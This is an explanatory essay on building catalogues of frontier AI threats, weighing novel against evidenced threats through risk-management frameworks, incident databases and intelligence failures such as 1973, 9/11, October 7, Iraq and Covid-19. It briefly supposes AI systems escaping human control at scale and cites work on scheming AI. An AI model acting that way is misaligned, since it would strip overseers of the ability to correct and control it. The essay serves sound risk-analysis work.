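# How to weigh novel threats against well-evidenced ones when cataloguing frontier AI risks

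## What is a catalogue of frontier AI threats, and why do novelty and plausibility conflict in it?

A threat catalogue is a maintained list of ways advanced AI could cause large-scale harm. AI companies, governments and researchers keep these lists to decide what to test for and prepare against. No list can include every threat, so its maintainers have to divide the space between threats supported by evidence and those that are so far only hypothetical.

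In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked the public to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to its models and to submit the "most unique, while still being probable" catastrophic misuse. These two criteria conflict. Judging that something is probable requires evidence from past incidents, experiments, the system's measured abilities, or the frequency of similar events. The less a scenario resembles past cases, the less of this evidence supports it, so nobody could call the most unusual scenarios probable with much confidence. OpenAI had presumably already thought of the scenarios with the strongest evidence.

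Criminal groups already use AI systems to help them break into company networks by familiar methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, including evidence from AI companies' own security analyses. By contrast, there is no known case of someone using AI to bring on a financial crisis in a strategically important country, which was the subject of a winning entry in OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*. Someone deciding whether to list these threats can check the first against evidence from real attacks but has to judge the second mostly by reasoning.

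### Scenarios, catalogues and registers

People use "frontier AI" in a looser and a stricter sense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats it as another name for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform a variety of tasks. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for the most advanced general-purpose AI. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, is more precise and counts a system as frontier only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The stricter sense matters more for a catalogue, because the most advanced systems may do things that no earlier system could, and the catalogue has to be ready before anyone has seen them do so.

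NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *threat scenario* in its computer security glossary as a set of discrete threat events, tied to one or more sources and partially ordered in time. This means that some steps must come before others, while the rest can happen in any order. The intrusion scenario fits this definition easily. In Ziosi and colleagues' version, a moderately resourced group uses AI to find targets, write malicious software and compose convincing messages, and then extorts money from small and medium-sized firms. AI reduces the skill and time that each step takes, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. The financial scenario can also be written as a series of events, but one of the middle steps requires a great many people and institutions to react in just the wrong way, and that step is untested.

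A catalogue collects such scenarios, or the categories they fall into; a list by category is a risk taxonomy. A risk register is a catalogue used for management, and it gives each risk a priority, a person responsible and a plan for reducing it. Ziosi and colleagues want registers also to state the assumptions and methods behind each entry and the changes between versions. This matters a good deal for entries about imagined threats. Years later, anyone can work out from incident reports why a company listed AI-assisted intrusion, but its reasons for listing a financial crisis will be lost unless the register records them.

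### What a listing leads to

Risk management usually follows five steps, which Ziosi and colleagues adapt from the international standard ISO 31000. Planning sets the scope and the acceptable level of risk. Identification finds and describes the risks. Analysis estimates how severe and how likely each one is. Evaluation compares that estimate with the acceptable level, and mitigation reduces any risk that exceeds it.

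Cataloguing belongs to the second stage, and the later stages work from the resulting list. If a threat isn't on it, nobody estimates its likelihood, even if it is high. The process can return to cataloguing when outside testers or monitoring after release find risks that the first pass missed, but this may be too late for a harm that unfolds quickly.

Listing a threat can have major consequences at AI companies. Many of them use what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments: if a model reaches a set level of a listed capability, the company tightens security, restricts access or halts development. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had tests for this threat because it was on their lists, and if it had been left off, there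 would have been no test result to trigger the safeguards.

### Possible, plausible, probable

OpenAI's entry form asked for "probable" misuses, but when the company announced the winners, it described the risks they had found as "unique, but still plausible". In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, van der Helm (2006) observed that people who study the future also often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably, and would gain from distinguishing them.

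A scenario is possible if nothing known rules it out. This test is so weak that both of the scenarios above pass it, as would thousands of others. Calling a scenario plausible requires a positive judgment that each of its steps could happen, given what people know. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) defines a scenario as plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". Judging its probability also requires a number, or at least a ranking. The gap between plausibility and probability grows with the length of the scenario. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an even chance of succeeding once the previous one has. Every step is plausible, but the whole scenario has only about a 3% chance of happening.

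So a catalogue can include a threat as plausible even if nobody thinks it likely, but people may not keep that distinction in practice. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested how different wordings affected the values that participants gave for future outcomes. Participants read "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way, while "surprising" drew more extreme values than either. The experiment was not about AI, and more extreme values are not necessarily more accurate. Still, it suggests that asking colleagues for "plausible" threats may not produce a wider list than asking for "probable" ones.

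### New harms and new routes

A scenario can be novel because it ends in a harm that has never happened, or because it reaches a familiar harm by an unfamiliar route. Some companies consider the novelty of the route in their safety rules. In the version of OpenAI's safety framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a model counts as "High" risk if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards. If it could open "unprecedented new pathways", it counts as "Critical", and further development stops until the safeguards reach a higher standard. The framework therefore applies its stricter rule to unfamiliar routes, even though they are harder to find evidence for.

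The intrusion scenario involves a known route to a known harm, though AI changes how fast an intrusion happens and what it costs to carry out. The financial scenario has a new route to an old harm, which makes it less speculative than it first looks. Financial crises have happened many times and economists can estimate what one costs, so only the chance of AI causing one is unclear. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that new medicines present the same problem. Nobody can be sure beforehand whether a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to measure it. For a scenario in which AI systems escape human control on a large scale, both the likelihood and the severity of the harm are guesses.

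A threat can be new to a catalogue but already common in the world if the people who wrote the catalogue all came from one field. Adding such a threat doesn't make the catalogue less plausible. Novelty and plausibility conflict only when the scenario is new to the world, and even then experiments can reduce the conflict. For example, testers can measure whether readers believe false financial news written by a model, although they can't set off a bank panic as a test.

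### Observed, imagined, not yet imagined

Carpenter and colleagues sort harmful events into those that people have observed, those that someone has imagined but nobody has observed, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Events move between these groups in only one direction. Someone thinks of an unimagined event and writes it down, and later it may happen. The formal model of risk they build on this division assumes that nobody forgets an event once it is recorded. Real organisations do forget, which is one reason a catalogue needs maintenance.

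AI-assisted intrusion belongs to the first class and the AI-made financial crisis to the second. But a threat's class depends on how specifically it is described. In the sample answer on OpenAI's form, an attacker uses AI to trick infrastructure workers into installing malicious software that allows a shutdown of the power grid. Although attackers had long deceived workers, the full sequence, including the use of AI, was imagined in 2023. People who disagree over whether a threat is "documented" may only be describing it at different levels of detail.

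A catalogue can hold entries from the first two classes and none from the third. A keeper who allows only observed events makes the mistake that Carpenter and colleagues, following the essayist Nassim Taleb, call the Lucretius problem, which is the belief that the worst harm in memory is the worst that can occur. The keeper can shrink the third class before its threats occur only by imagining them. But imagination produces entries for impossible events as readily as for possible ones, and the written entries look alike.

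### Two ways to get the list wrong

A catalogue can err by omitting a real threat or by listing one that will never occur. If it omits a real threat, nobody tests for it, monitors it or plans a response, and most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation that keeps the catalogue. Listing a threat that will never occur burdens the organisation itself more, because specialists build unnecessary tests and the safeguards may get in the way of legitimate users.

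A single empty entry does little harm, but a hundred of them take attention away from everything else. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* warns that in ordinary computer security, listing every possible hazard can overwhelm the analysis when an organisation's risk management is immature. Ziosi and colleagues note that taxonomies without empirical data can give a misleading sense of completeness. Padding a catalogue may therefore make omissions harder to notice.

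Governments face the same two errors on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

When a catalogue omits a real threat, the mistake becomes clear once the threat occurs. It is much harder to discover that a listed threat isn't real. A year without an AI-caused financial crisis, for example, is what we would expect if such a crisis were impossible, if it were possible but rare, or if precautions had worked. Someone who revises the catalogue only in response to events will therefore add entries after each shock and seldom find a reason to remove one.

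### Why AI makes the choice harder

Frontier AI has a short history, whereas drug regulators know most of the harms they are looking for and get enough cases from trials for statistics. The same AI model may serve a hospital, a bank and a criminal, so there is no single setting in which to look for failures. The systems also change while people study them. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. A scenario that reviewers of the catalogue rightly considered implausible may be possible with the next model.

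Relying on recorded incidents is an obvious remedy, but public incident databases can miss harms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218, along with 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident. The paper also describes what must happen before a harm is included. Someone has to detect it and recognise AI as the cause, and a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions. Victims of AI-assisted intrusion can easily fail to recognise AI as the cause, since they see the break-in and not the tool used to carry it out.

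The recorded incidents are a skewed sample. Both databases draw mainly on news, and Mengesha and colleagues judge that they are most likely to include cases that are acute, dramatic and novel, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country will probably never appear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that large English-speaking AI companies are over-represented. The databases also tend to miss technical misbehaviour by AI systems when it kills nobody, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), and reports can take months to reach them.

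Even for recorded cases, counts can mislead. A rising total may reflect more harm per use, more use, or only more press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries covering two cases for 2024, and twelve entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025, although only six of the twelve described individual people. Mandatory reporting has so far done little to fill the gaps in the record. California's scheme covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and it does not require public disclosure.

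Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the recorded events may be those that drew the most public attention, not the most probable or severe. This complicates the choice between documented and imagined threats, because novel cases are more likely to be recorded. Someone who relies on incident databases to avoid speculation is using a collection that journalists have already filtered, partly by how surprising each case was.

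## Did past surprises come from a lack of imagination or from disbelief?

Intelligence services had to choose between documented and imagined threats long before AI companies did. After the services' worst mistakes, governments often appointed reviewers who could read secret files and question the officials involved. The reviewers' reports are an unusually good record of what people knew beforehand and why they dismissed it.

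If nobody had thought of an attack before it came, a catalogue should include more strange threats. But if someone had described the attack and colleagues didn't believe it, more entries would not have helped, because people misjudged a warning they already had. Officials can also believe a warning and fail to act on it, or believe in a threat that doesn't exist.

### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. Israeli intelligence had watched both armies gather at the front. In late September, King Hussein of Jordan had warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. A few days before the war, Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers suggesting that a large Egyptian exercise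 near the Suez Canal was cover for a real crossing. His superior did not pass them on. The night before the attack, a highly placed Egyptian agent told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day.

Military Intelligence discounted most of this because of a theory that Israelis came to call "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Good secret sources had supported the theory, and it seems to have described Egyptian thinking fairly well until late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided on a limited war without waiting for the aircraft. Israeli analysts continued to rely on the theory after the evidence for it was out of date.

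An earlier alarm had also strengthened their confidence. In the spring of 1973, similar reports had led the chief of staff, David Elazar, to put the army on a costly alert. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and no war came. When Zeira gave the same estimate in October, he had recently been right.

In its first findings, published in April 1974, the Agranat Commission concluded that Military Intelligence had received plenty of warning but misread it because of a stubborn attachment to the conception. It also faulted Zeira for assuring the army that he could give enough notice to call up the reserves. The commission recommended removing Zeira and Elazar and largely cleared the political leaders. Interviewed in *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph stresses that many people inside Military Intelligence had sensed the danger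 and that Zeira ignored them. An Egyptian attack was easy to imagine in 1973, since the two countries had been at war only a few years before.

### September 11

On September 11, 2001, members of al-Qaeda flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, killing nearly 3,000 people. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, an independent panel, reported failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and judged that "the most important failure was one of imagination".

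This finding is somewhat at odds with the commission's own evidence. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix raised the possibility that bin Laden was sending students to American flight schools. On 6 August the president's daily intelligence briefing included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". That month agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, an inexperienced flight student who wanted to learn to fly a large jet. When an agent at FBI headquarters complained that Minneapolis was getting people worked up, a supervisor in Minneapolis replied that he was trying to keep someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent told him that this was not going to happen.

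The method wasn't new either. The men who hijacked an Air France plane in 1994 had apparently meant to destroy it over Paris, and a plotter caught in Manila in 1995 said he had thought of flying a plane into CIA headquarters. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered suicide hijacking in 1999 and thought it unlikely, because hijackers who die cannot bargain for the release of prisoners. That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from earlier hijackings.

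The commission used "imagination" to include a whole routine that the United States had developed after Pearl Harbor to detect surprise attacks. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, identify the warning signs of each kind of attack and collect intelligence on them, and the government sets up defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The commission found that US agencies had not followed these steps for aircraft used as weapons. Only the first step takes imagination in the everyday sense, so the commission's "failure of imagination" includes much that others would call neglect or disbelief.

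Some of the failures had little to do with imagination or disbelief. The CIA knew early in 2000 that two future 9/11 hijackers had attended a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia, and that one of them had a US visa. It did not have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001.

### October 7, 2023

The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. According to *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan over a year earlier. They code-named the document, which was about 40 pages long, "Jericho Wall". Under the plan, Hamas would open with rockets, use drones to disable the cameras and automated guns on the border, break through at 60 points and overrun the base that housed the army's Gaza Division. Hamas followed the plan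 closely.

Israel had known of the idea even earlier. In a 2016 memorandum, its defence ministry predicted an invasion in which Hamas would seize hostages and occupy Israeli communities. An inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found that Israel had learned of a battle plan as early as 2018 but that the agency had not considered it a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025).

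In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, told colleagues that dozens of Hamas commandos had spent a day rehearsing how to shoot down aircraft and take over a kibbutz and a military training base. She wrote that the exercise fully matched Jericho Wall. A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and suggested waiting. She wrote, "I utterly refute that the scenario is imaginary," and reminded her colleagues of 1973.

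The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the division's intelligence officer told her this was a "completely imaginary scenario". She went back to the division's commanders at the end of September, and he decided to discuss the matter after the Sukkot holiday. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email from around that time in which a Unit 8200 sergeant identified as "V" warned that this was "no longer a plan only on paper".

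The July warning was narrower than it looks now. The analyst correctly judged that Hamas had become able to carry out the plan, but she did not predict that war was imminent or dispute the common view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was uninterested in one. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to a military review panel, reports that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that the plan was workable.

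Senior officers had several reasons for disagreeing. Most of them took the plan as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build, and armies write many plans they never use. Southern Command had prepared for, at worst, a surprise attack by several dozen fighters at six to eight points. In November 2022, its staff gave one page of a document of about 60 pages to the possibility of a large assault above ground, which they called a "raid". The General Staff thought Gaza's main threat was its roughly 15,000 rockets, and most intelligence resources went to that threat. It was the well-evidenced one, because Hamas had fired rockets at Israel in every recent war.

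Hamas had also stayed out of two short rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza, in 2022 and 2023. Israeli analysts concluded that fear of Israel was holding it back. But Ynetnews reports that Hamas came close to carrying out Jericho Wall at least twice in those years without Israeli intelligence noticing, so some of the quiet that analysts attributed to fear was evidence against their conclusion.

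Some of the people who should have judged the plan did not see it in time. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, has said that he learned of it only after the war began. Some senior officers who read it in its last year did not know that its core was already five years old. Sources told Ynetnews that if the officers had known, Southern Command might have asked for more troops. Carpenter and colleagues' model assumes that nobody forgets a recorded threat. The Israeli army still had the plan on record, but some officers who read it lacked the history that would have made it more believable.

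Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the army received at least five warnings in the hours before the attack, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards in Gaza. Officers explained away each one, mainly because similar things had happened before and nothing had followed.

Stein's *Bringing Politics Back In* adds a political explanation. In the summer of 2023, the leaders of two intelligence agencies warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that Israel's enemies saw its domestic divisions as weakness and might go to war. She argues that he discounted the warning because it conflicted with his political priorities. In her view, he also had no incentive to question the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas, because it suited a governing coalition whose far-right members cared most about the West Bank. If Stein is right, better analysis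 alone would not have been enough. But her account of his motives is an inference, and Israel has not yet held an official inquiry with the power to examine political leaders.

### What the Israeli reviews have found so far

The Israeli army published its own first investigation in February 2025. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that the investigation found a gross underestimate of Hamas's capabilities. The Center for Israel Education (2025) matched three of the investigation's findings to the Agranat Commission's, including missed warning signs and underestimation of the enemy.

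A panel of former officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The panel's official summary states that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite". Israel National News lists six causes the panel identified, including a mistaken picture of Hamas and the lack of engagement with Jericho Wall.

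Turgeman's team found many of the army's inquiries inadequate and noticed that none had covered the handling of the plan. In November 2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, therefore appointed a second panel under another retired general, Roni Numa. Fabian reported in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* that Numa had two months to present conclusions. He was still investigating in July 2026, when he first spoke publicly about the work. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026) quotes him as admitting that "we did not understand Hamas", although its plans had been within the army's reach for nearly a decade. He also criticised units that had wanted to replace Arabic-speaking listeners with speech-to-text software.

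Neither panel was asked to examine politicians. On 25 November 2026 Israel's new parliament voted 65 to 50, in a preliminary reading, for a state commission of inquiry that Netanyahu had long opposed. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that the bill needs three more readings and that the commission would have to issue an interim report within a year of its creation. Such an inquiry may change the current account of who disbelieved what, particularly among top leaders.

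### Iraq's weapons

The three attacks suggest that officials should take alarming scenarios more seriously, but American and British officials did so in 2002 and were wrong. That October, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them years before.

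The story was very plausible because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had repeatedly deceived United Nations inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, those inspectors had discovered that its nuclear programme was much further along than American intelligence had believed. Analysts who remembered that embarrassment did not want to underestimate Iraq again.

An American commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who was handled by German intelligence and turned out to be a fabricator. The CIA believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, while engineers at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better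 suited to ordinary rockets. The commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof. They wanted evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons and tended to attribute the absence of evidence to Iraqi concealment, a way of reasoning that lets no finding count against the scenario.

Lord Butler's committee, which reviewed the British intelligence in 2004, found weak checks on human sources. It also found a tendency to overreact to earlier errors, which allowed worst-case estimates to lose their caveats and become "the prevailing wisdom".

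The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme, and some CIA officers distrusted Curveball. Like the Unit 8200 analyst twenty years later, they failed to persuade others, though they were doubting a threat rather than warning of one. Hardly anyone explored the possibility that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had given up the weapons and was bluffing to deter his neighbours. So the Iraq error was partly a failure to imagine a harmless scenario.

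### The wrong pandemic

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, describes how the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic. British planners had expected a pandemic for years and ranked it among the gravest risks the country faced. But they expected influenza, which had caused all the major pandemics of the previous hundred years apart from HIV.

For each risk, British officials described a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they considered plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations, and departments planned for it. In the 2017 public risk register, the worst case for pandemic influenza was up to 750,000 deaths. New infectious diseases had a separate entry, with a worst case of several thousand people falling ill and perhaps 100 deaths. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

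The threat of a dangerous new coronavirus had therefore already been imagined and listed. SARS had spread between countries in 2003, MERS had caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015, and in 2016 British health officials held an exercise called Alice on a MERS outbreak. The participants discussed contact tracing and quarantine, but planning for a large epidemic still followed the 2011 influenza strategy. That strategy largely assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so Britain prepared to cope with the deaths and did little to build ways to prevent them, such as mass testing. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of a single worst case for each risk.

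This failure is a problem for anyone who wants a catalogue to favour well-evidenced threats. The planners were right to list influenza, which had the better evidence. But they wrongly treated it as representative of all pandemics, and they gave the less familiar threat a precise-looking size based on little evidence.

### Sorting the failures

Most of these cases contain more than one kind of error.

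| Case | Never imagined | Imagined but disbelieved | Believed but not acted on | Believed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | | Egypt's exercise was cover for war | | Egypt would wait for better aircraft |
| September 11 | Perhaps the full plot | A suicide hijacking in the United States | Al-Qaeda wanted to strike inside the country | Hijackers would want to bargain |
| October 7 | | Hamas could invade on a large scale | | Israel had deterred Hamas |
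| Iraq | A disarmed Iraq that was bluffing (almost nobody explored it) | The tubes were for rockets | | Iraq had stockpiles |
| Covid-19 | | A coronavirus could cause a very large epidemic | A serious pandemic was coming | It would behave like influenza |

On this evidence, disbelief was a more common failure than lack of imagination. All five cases involved disbelief, while only September 11 and Iraq have an entry under "never imagined", and both entries are qualified. Every case also has an entry under "believed wrongly", because officials rarely dismissed a threat out of general scepticism. They dismissed it because it contradicted something else they believed, usually with some evidence. Whoever keeps a catalogue could therefore record the reasons for rating a threat low and the date of the evidence, so that someone can later check whether the reasons still hold. For example, the conception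 would probably have looked weaker in 1973 if it had been marked "true as of 1971".

Whether anyone had imagined September 11 depends on the level of detail, as with the AI-assisted attack on the power grid. US officials believed that al-Qaeda wanted to attack the United States. Few took seriously the idea that it would use airliners to do so, and there is no sign that anyone outside the plot had imagined an attack with four planes on those targets on that date.

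### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of why warnings fail. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the Japanese attack in December 1941. Wohlstetter called evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory material around it noise. She argued that the United States was surprised because of the amount of noise, not a lack of signals.

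One of her examples is a message that Tokyo sent its consulate in Honolulu in September 1941, asking for the positions of warships in Pearl Harbor, with the harbour divided into areas. The message now looks like preparation for an air raid, but it was recognizable as a signal only once people knew what to look for. At the time, American analysts were also reading Japanese requests for information on ships in Manila, Panama and west coast ports, and they had many signs of a Japanese move into South-East Asia, which did take place.

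In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A catalogue is most likely to make this mistake when it includes only documented threats. But Wohlstetter's own argument suggests that imagining more scenarios can add noise as well as reveal signals, because each new scenario gives analysts another thing to look for, and material that was irrelevant before may now seem to fit it.

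Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) disputes that the signals were there. It compares Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned of a Japanese attack in advance and the navy prepared an ambush. Levite argued that the difference lay mostly in the quality of the information. Before Pearl Harbor, nothing the Americans had read named Hawaii as a target, and much of what people later called a warning only resembled one. On his account, collecting better evidence matters more than imagination or belief. This fits Pearl Harbor better than it fits October 7, when Israel had the enemy's plan and had observed the rehearsal.

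The political scientist Richard Betts drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). He argued that the crucial mistakes in the best-known failures were usually made by leaders who received warnings but did not accept them or act in time, and seldom by the people who gathered the information. This was partly because the evidence was ambiguous. Leaders have to interpret such evidence using their existing beliefs, which usually serve them well.

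Betts found a drawback in each of the standard remedies. If analysts always report the worst case, they make the government spend heavily and may provoke the enemy, and leaders soon learn to ignore them. If someone's permanent job is to disagree, colleagues may come to treat the disagreement as a ritual. Reforms after a failure tend to fix the last error and make the opposite one more likely. Lord Butler's committee found much the same a quarter of a century later. Betts thought that reform could make warning slightly more reliable, and that governments should also plan for when warning fails.

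He later applied this to Iraq in *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (2007). He argued that, given Iraq's history, the best guess in 2002 was that it probably had some weapons, and that the analysts' real fault was being so sure of it. Being wrong did not in itself prove that they had reasoned badly. The same must hold for the officers who doubted Jericho Wall, although their doubt is harder to defend after the July rehearsal.

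### Hindsight and the missing cases

Everyone who reads these reviews already knows what happened, which can make it seem more likely in hindsight. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some participants which outcome had supposedly occurred, giving different groups different answers. Participants then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who had been told an outcome tended to rate it as much more likely than those who had been told nothing. Knowing an outcome also changed which facts in the description they thought mattered. Reviewers of an intelligence failure know the outcome too, and they cannot choose to forget it.

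A second problem is that we mostly learn about these cases from inquiries, which governments hold after disasters. No commission examined the alert of spring 1973, or the many enemy plans that Israeli officers rightly judged to be wishful. If one looks only at disasters, every dismissed warning turns out to have been true, and dismissing warnings looks foolish, but the people who dismissed them had also seen the warnings that proved false.

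The number of warnings people write weakens the finding that somebody had usually imagined the attack. A large intelligence service employs thousands of people who write down possible dangers, and novelists and journalists write down more. After almost any event, a determined investigator will find someone who described something like it. The investigator also has to ask what evidence set that warning apart, at the time, from the ones that came to nothing. The Unit 8200 analyst had such evidence in a captured plan and an observed rehearsal that matched it.

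Successful warnings are also missing from the record. If Israel had reinforced the border in August 2023 and Hamas had called off its attack, the analyst might have gained a reputation for raising false alarms. Erik Dahl tried to correct for this in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by studying plots that the authorities had stopped alongside those that succeeded. He found that broad warnings were common before attacks and did little good. Authorities succeeded when they had specific information about a plot and leaders were willing to listen. That willingness mattered only together with precise evidence, so his comparison does not support blaming surprises on either a lack of imagination or disbelief alone.

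### How often a warning should be right

Some arithmetic shows why sensible people disbelieve warnings. Suppose an agency looks into 1,000 possible attacks, one of which is real. Its analysts are good, and raise the alarm for 90% of real attacks and only 5% of those that will never happen.

It is easier to count with a larger number. Out of 100,000 possible attacks, 100 are real, and the analysts warn of 90 of these. The other 99,900 are not real, but 5% of them also set off an alarm, which makes 4,995 false ones. Altogether there are 5,085 warnings, and 90 of them are right. In other words

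P(real, given a warning) = 90 ÷ 5,085 ≈ 1.8%.

About 55 of these warnings are false for each true one, so an officer who dismissed them all would be right more than 98% of the time but would miss every attack the analysts had caught. The officer would also learn the wrong lesson from being right so often. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any intelligence service, but the result does not depend much on them as long as real attacks are rare.

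Imagining more threats barely makes warnings more reliable. Even if the analysts imagined enough to catch every real attack, a warning would be right only 2% of the time. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise that to about 3.5%. For a warning to be as likely right as wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

The starting frequency matters most. One in 1,000 might be fair for a vague report that some group would like to attack, but it is surely too low for a group that has written a detailed plan, built up the forces for it and rehearsed it. If one in 20 such cases is real, the same analysts with the same error rates will be right about 49% of the time. The colonel who called the exercise imaginary was perhaps treating it as one more in a long series of Hamas plans, when the rehearsal should have moved it into a much smaller and more dangerous class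 of cases. A catalogue that describes a threat only in general terms can lead its readers into the same mistake, because they cannot see when new evidence has moved an entry from one class to the other.

A second opinion can make warnings much more reliable if it is independent. Suppose that another team with the same error rates examines only the 5,085 cases that set off an alarm. It confirms 81 of the 90 real attacks and about 250 of the false alarms, so a warning that passes both teams is right about 24% of the time, but nine more attacks are missed. This calculation assumes that the two teams' errors are independent. In 2023 both the Shin Bet and the army thought that the invasion plan was unrealistic, but both also believed that Israel had deterred Hamas, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than two independent judgments would have been.

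## Do red cells and devil's advocates find threats that others miss?

Intelligence services have assigned people to disagree, to try to get second opinions that are more independent than those of the Shin Bet and the Israeli army. A devil's advocate builds the strongest case against the prevailing judgment, whether or not they believe it. A red cell is a small team that thinks as an adversary would, or writes unconventional assessments outside the normal line of review.

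Red cells and devil's advocacy are both structured analytic techniques, meaning written procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit and open to challenge. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) follows a US government guide in sorting these techniques into three groups. Diagnostic techniques expose assumptions, contrarian ones challenge current thinking, and imaginative ones encourage new perspectives. For a threat catalogue, the more practical distinction is between techniques that produce new scenarios and those that need an existing judgment to challenge. The second kind may lead colleagues to reconsider a threat they have dismissed, but will rarely find one that nobody has thought of.

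### Challenging a judgment

Suppose an AI company has left financial crises caused by AI out of its catalogue because its staff believe that regulators would step in before a panic spread. Under the procedure in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a devil's advocate first writes down this judgment, the assumptions behind it and the evidence for it. The advocate picks the assumption that looks weakest, perhaps that regulators can act faster than depositors can withdraw their money through banking apps. The advocate then checks the evidence for gaps, unreliable sources and signs of deception, and gathers whatever supports a different conclusion. The advocate presents the results to colleagues and, if the flaws are serious, writes a separate paper, labelled as devil's advocacy so that nobody takes it for the official view.

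*Devil's Advocacy*, an online summary of the method, recommends it when a group has worked on an issue for a long time or when a mistake would have serious consequences. It also suggests using the method when a manager wants to reaffirm the group's confidence in its judgments, which is less promising because the manager has already decided that the challenge should confirm them.

The Team A/Team B method suits disputes between two strongly held views. Each team collects the evidence for its side, notes what information is missing and sets out its assumptions and logic. The teams then present their cases to a panel of colleagues and rebut each other, and the panel recommends what to investigate next. Team members may sincerely believe what they argue, while a devil's advocate doesn't have to.

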